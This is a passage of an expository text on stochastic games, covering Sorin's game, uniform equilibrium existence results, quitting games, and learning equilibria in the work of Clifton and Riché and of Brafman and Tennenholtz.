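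The row player's payoffs are those of the Big Match, so its minmax payoff is 1/2. The column player can secure 2/3 by playing Left with probability 2/3 at every stage, and for any ε > 0 the row player can hold the column player to at most 2/3 + ε. The minmax payoffs are therefore (1/2, 2/3).

These are also the only equilibrium payoffs at every finite horizon. To see this, suppose that n stages remain and that the claim holds for n − 1 stages. Neither player can choose its first action with certainty. For example, if the row player were sure to play Top, the column player would play Right, and the row player would then prefer Bottom. Both must therefore randomise, which requires each to be indifferent between its two actions. Let s be the probability of Top and t the probability of Left. The column player is indifferent if

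$$(1-s)\left(1+\tfrac23(n-1)\right)=2ns+(1-s)\,\tfrac23(n-1),$$

which gives s = 1/(2n + 1). The row player is indifferent if

$$nt=(1-t)+\tfrac12(n-1),$$

which gives t = 1/2. The totals are then n/2 and 2n/3, so the averages are again 1/2 and 2/3. Sorin shows that the discounted game has the same equilibrium payoffs for every λ, with s = λ/(λ + 2) and t = 1/2.

For the infinite game, Sorin uses what later authors call a uniform equilibrium payoff. This is a payoff vector for which, given any ε > 0, some strategy profile yields averages within ε of the vector at every sufficiently long horizon, and no player can gain more than ε by deviating. In Sorin's game, these vectors form the segment from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3).

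No other vector is possible. While the row player keeps playing Bottom, the two payoffs add up to 1 at each stage. But the players can secure almost 1/2 and 2/3, which add up to 7/6, so at least one player falls short of what it could secure by about 1/12 or more. The row player must therefore eventually play Top with probability close to 1. After that, the payoffs are (1, 0) or (0, 2) forever, and the earlier stages do not affect the limit, so the long-run payoffs (x, y) satisfy 2x + y = 2. Since x is at least 1/2 and y is at least 2/3, only the segment remains.

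To reach the point (a, 2 − 2a) on the segment, the column player plays Left with probability a at every stage. The row player uses a version of the counting strategy for the Big Match, which makes Top more likely when the frequency of Left has exceeded a. With probability close to 1, the row player eventually plays Top. The row player cannot do better, because Top gives an expected payoff of a per stage and Bottom gives 1 − a, which is no larger.

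The column player would like to play Right when the row player plays Top. But playing Right more often makes the row player less likely to play Top, so the column player can hardly raise the chance that play ends at (0, 2). If the row player never plays Top, the column player plays Left in at most about a fraction a of the stages, so its average payoff is at most about a. This is no more than 2 − 2a, because a is at most 2/3.

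The point (1/2, 2/3) is not on the segment, because it gives 2x + y = 5/3. The difference comes from how long the row player waits before playing Top. In the T-stage equilibrium, the column player tosses a fair coin, so its average payoff is 1/2 while the row player plays Bottom and 1 once the row player has played Top. Its overall average can be 2/3 only if the row player plays Bottom for two-thirds of the stages on average, whatever T is. If the row player played Top sooner, the column player would switch to Right. In a uniform equilibrium, the length of the wait does not depend on T, so the fraction of stages spent waiting tends to 0 as T grows.

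The uniform equilibria also allow small losses that an exact equilibrium forbids. If the column player plays Left with probability a above 1/2, the row player loses 2a − 1 for each stage it delays playing Top. The average loss is negligible in a long enough game, but in an exact T-stage equilibrium the row player would play Top at once.

The T-stage equilibrium strategies have a limit that is not an equilibrium. At any fixed stage, the probability of Top tends to 0 as T grows, so in the limit the row player always plays Bottom while the column player tosses a coin. Each gets 1/2, but the column player could get 1 by always playing Left.

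Sorin notes that no stronger definition of equilibrium could close the gap, because each finite game has only one equilibrium payoff vector. The equilibrium strategies also do not guarantee the payoffs they produce. If the row player never plays Top, the column player's coin toss gives it only 1/2, although another strategy would guarantee it 2/3.

### When a uniform equilibrium exists

Mertens had shown that the equilibrium payoffs of discounted games always have at least one limit point as λ goes to 0. Proving that such a point is always an equilibrium payoff of the infinite game would have proved that every finite stochastic game has an equilibrium payoff. Sorin's game ruled out this approach, so later existence proofs needed other methods.

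Neyman reviews the main results on the existence of uniform equilibrium payoffs. Solan proved in 1999 that they exist in three-player games with a single non-absorbing state, and Vieille proved in 2000 that they exist in every finite two-player game. Thuijsman and Raghavan proved the same for games with any number of players in which at most one player has a choice in each state.

Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite game also has a uniform equilibrium payoff if a mediator can send private signals to the players at each stage. The signals recommend actions, and a player gains almost nothing by ignoring them. In November 2026 it was still unknown whether every finite game with three or more players has a uniform equilibrium payoff without a mediator. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille,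 2025) calls this one of the main open problems in game theory.

A game of Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze shows what a third player can change. Solan discusses it in the 2003 chapter *Uniform Equilibrium*. At each stage, three players choose whether to continue or quit, and everyone gets 0 until someone quits. If exactly one player quits, the payoffs are fixed forever as follows:

| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
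|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If two players quit together, one of them gets 1 and the other 0, and the player who continued gets 1. If all three quit, everyone gets 0.

The game has no stationary equilibrium, exact or approximate. For example, if only player 1 ever quits, player 3 gets 0 and would rather quit and get 1. However, there is an equilibrium in which the players take turns. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 at the first stage, player 2 at the second, player 3 at the third, and then the cycle repeats. The expected payoffs are (1, 2, 1). Player 1 gets 1 by quitting and would also expect 1 after continuing, so it is willing to randomize. Neither of the others gains by quitting out of turn.

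This is an example of a quitting game, where play continues only if every player continues. Solan and Vieille's new theorem concerns other games with a single non-absorbing state, in which everyone gets 0 until play ends and a positive payoff afterwards. They group the action combinations that keep play going, putting two together if players can move between them by changing one action at a time without ending the game. The theorem applies if, in every group, some set of two or more players can end the game by changing their actions together, but no smaller subset of them can.

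In these games, waiting can only lower the average, so under any fixed profile the T-stage average never falls as T grows, and it always converges. An equilibrium under the long-run average is therefore also a uniform equilibrium. In a companion result, Solan and Vieille announce that public random signals are enough to ensure an equilibrium in games with more states, where everyone likewise gets 0 until play ends.

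Public randomness can also come from the game itself. Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026), in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, extend quitting games by letting payoffs depend on the stage and on random events that everyone observes. They prove that approximate equilibria exist for any number of players if these events never run out of randomness, for example because everyone sees a new coin toss at each stage. The players can use the tosses to decide who should quit next and with what probability.

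Three players do not need this randomness, because they can fix a suitable order in advance. For more than three players without it, Simon and colleagues do not know whether an approximate equilibrium always exists. They attribute the difficulty to the infinite horizon, since if the game had a last stage, an equilibrium could be constructed by working backwards from it.

### Learning algorithms as strategies

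The definition of the payoff also affects which learning algorithms count as good. Clifton and Riché consider two actors who each choose a learning algorithm to play a stochastic game for them. In this learning game, the algorithms are the strategies, and each actor's payoff is the lower limit of its expected T-stage averages. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither actor can gain by deploying a different one.

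A learning algorithm may use the whole history, so its average payoff need not converge. Clifton and Riché define the payoff as the lower limit of the average. This affects their measure of welfare, for example the sum of the two payoffs, because lower limits are not additive. Suppose two algorithms take turns exploiting each other in the prisoner's dilemma, in runs that double in length. Their payoffs add up to −3 at every stage, but each algorithm's average has lower limit −2, so their measured welfare is −4, the same as for permanent mutual defection.

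Learning games usually have many equilibria, as the folk theorem would suggest. Clifton and Riché therefore propose that the actors coordinate on one that maximises welfare. Their algorithm, learning tit-for-tat, learns a policy that is best for both players together and punishes the other player if that player seems to be deviating from it. Each player observes only the other's actions, not the probabilities behind them, so the algorithm uses a statistical test to detect deviations.

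Such a test can raise false alarms, so permanent punishment is riskier here than in the folk theorem, where every deviation is visible. Under permanent punishment, a single false alarm could lower the long-run average. A punishment of fixed length affects that average only if false alarms keep recurring. Learning tit-for-tat punishes for one episode of 20 stages.

In Clifton and Riché's experiments, the algorithm learned to cooperate with a copy of itself and with an opponent designed to exploit its test. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players gradually reduced their random exploration over the first 3,000 episodes, or 60,000 stages. None of these stages directly affects the payoff as Clifton and Riché define it.

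Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, also start from the lower limit of the averages, but they add a deadline. Two players repeatedly play a game with k actions each, without knowing the payoff table at first. Within a number of stages polynomial in k and the required accuracy, both players must average nearly as much as in an equilibrium of the one-shot game. Any deviation must also become unprofitable within a polynomial number of stages, except with a small probability.

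Without this requirement, an algorithm that takes $2^k$ stages to learn a game with $k$ actions can have the same long-run average as one that takes $k^2$. For 50 actions, the first takes more than $10^{15}$ stages and the second takes 2,500. Brafman and Tennenholtz argue that designers want their agents to learn quickly. They add that a choice that brings gains soon and does harm only after exponentially many stages "does not seem too irrational".

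Their algorithm first tries all k² pairs of actions, then computes an equilibrium of the one-shot game and plays it from then on. If one player deviates, the other tries to minimise the deviator's payoff, even if parts of the payoff table are still unknown. The punisher assumes any untried pair of actions would give the deviator nothing. If this assumption makes the punishment too weak, play soon reaches an untried pair and reveals its payoffs. This can happen at most k² times, so the punishment takes effect within polynomial time.

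In the prisoner's dilemma, this algorithm settles on mutual defection. A second version maximises the players' total payoff and allows them to pay each other if necessary. Here it tries the four pairs of actions once and then cooperates, without any payments. Each player loses 2 in total during the first four stages compared with constant cooperation, so

$$U_T=-1-\frac2T\qquad\text{for }T\ge4.$$

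After 100 stages the average is −1.02.

These algorithms require each player to see the other's payoffs. Otherwise, efficient learning may be impossible. Brafman and Tennenholtz show this with two games that look the same to player 1. In one, the only equilibrium gives player 2 a payoff of 9, but player 2 would get 10 if both players used their equilibrium actions from the other game. Player 2 can therefore gain by acting as if they were playing the other game.

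For stochastic games, Brafman and Tennenholtz study only the version that maximises total payoff, citing a lack of general results on equilibria under the long-run average, although Vieille had already proved that approximate equilibria exist for two players. The number of actions no longer determines how long learning should take, because the state may change slowly. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore also allow time polynomial in the mixing time, which is how long the best joint plan takes to come within a given margin of its long-run average from every starting state.

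In the lake, the best joint plan is for both boats to fish lightly. If the lake starts depleted, it takes four stages on average to recover, and each boat loses 1 per stage while it waits. Each boat's average over T stages is therefore about 2 − 4/T, which comes within 0.01 of 2 after about 400 stages. The algorithm requires this mixing time in advance. If the players do not know it, they can try progressively larger guesses, which Brafman and Tennenholtz call a standard but imperfect solution.
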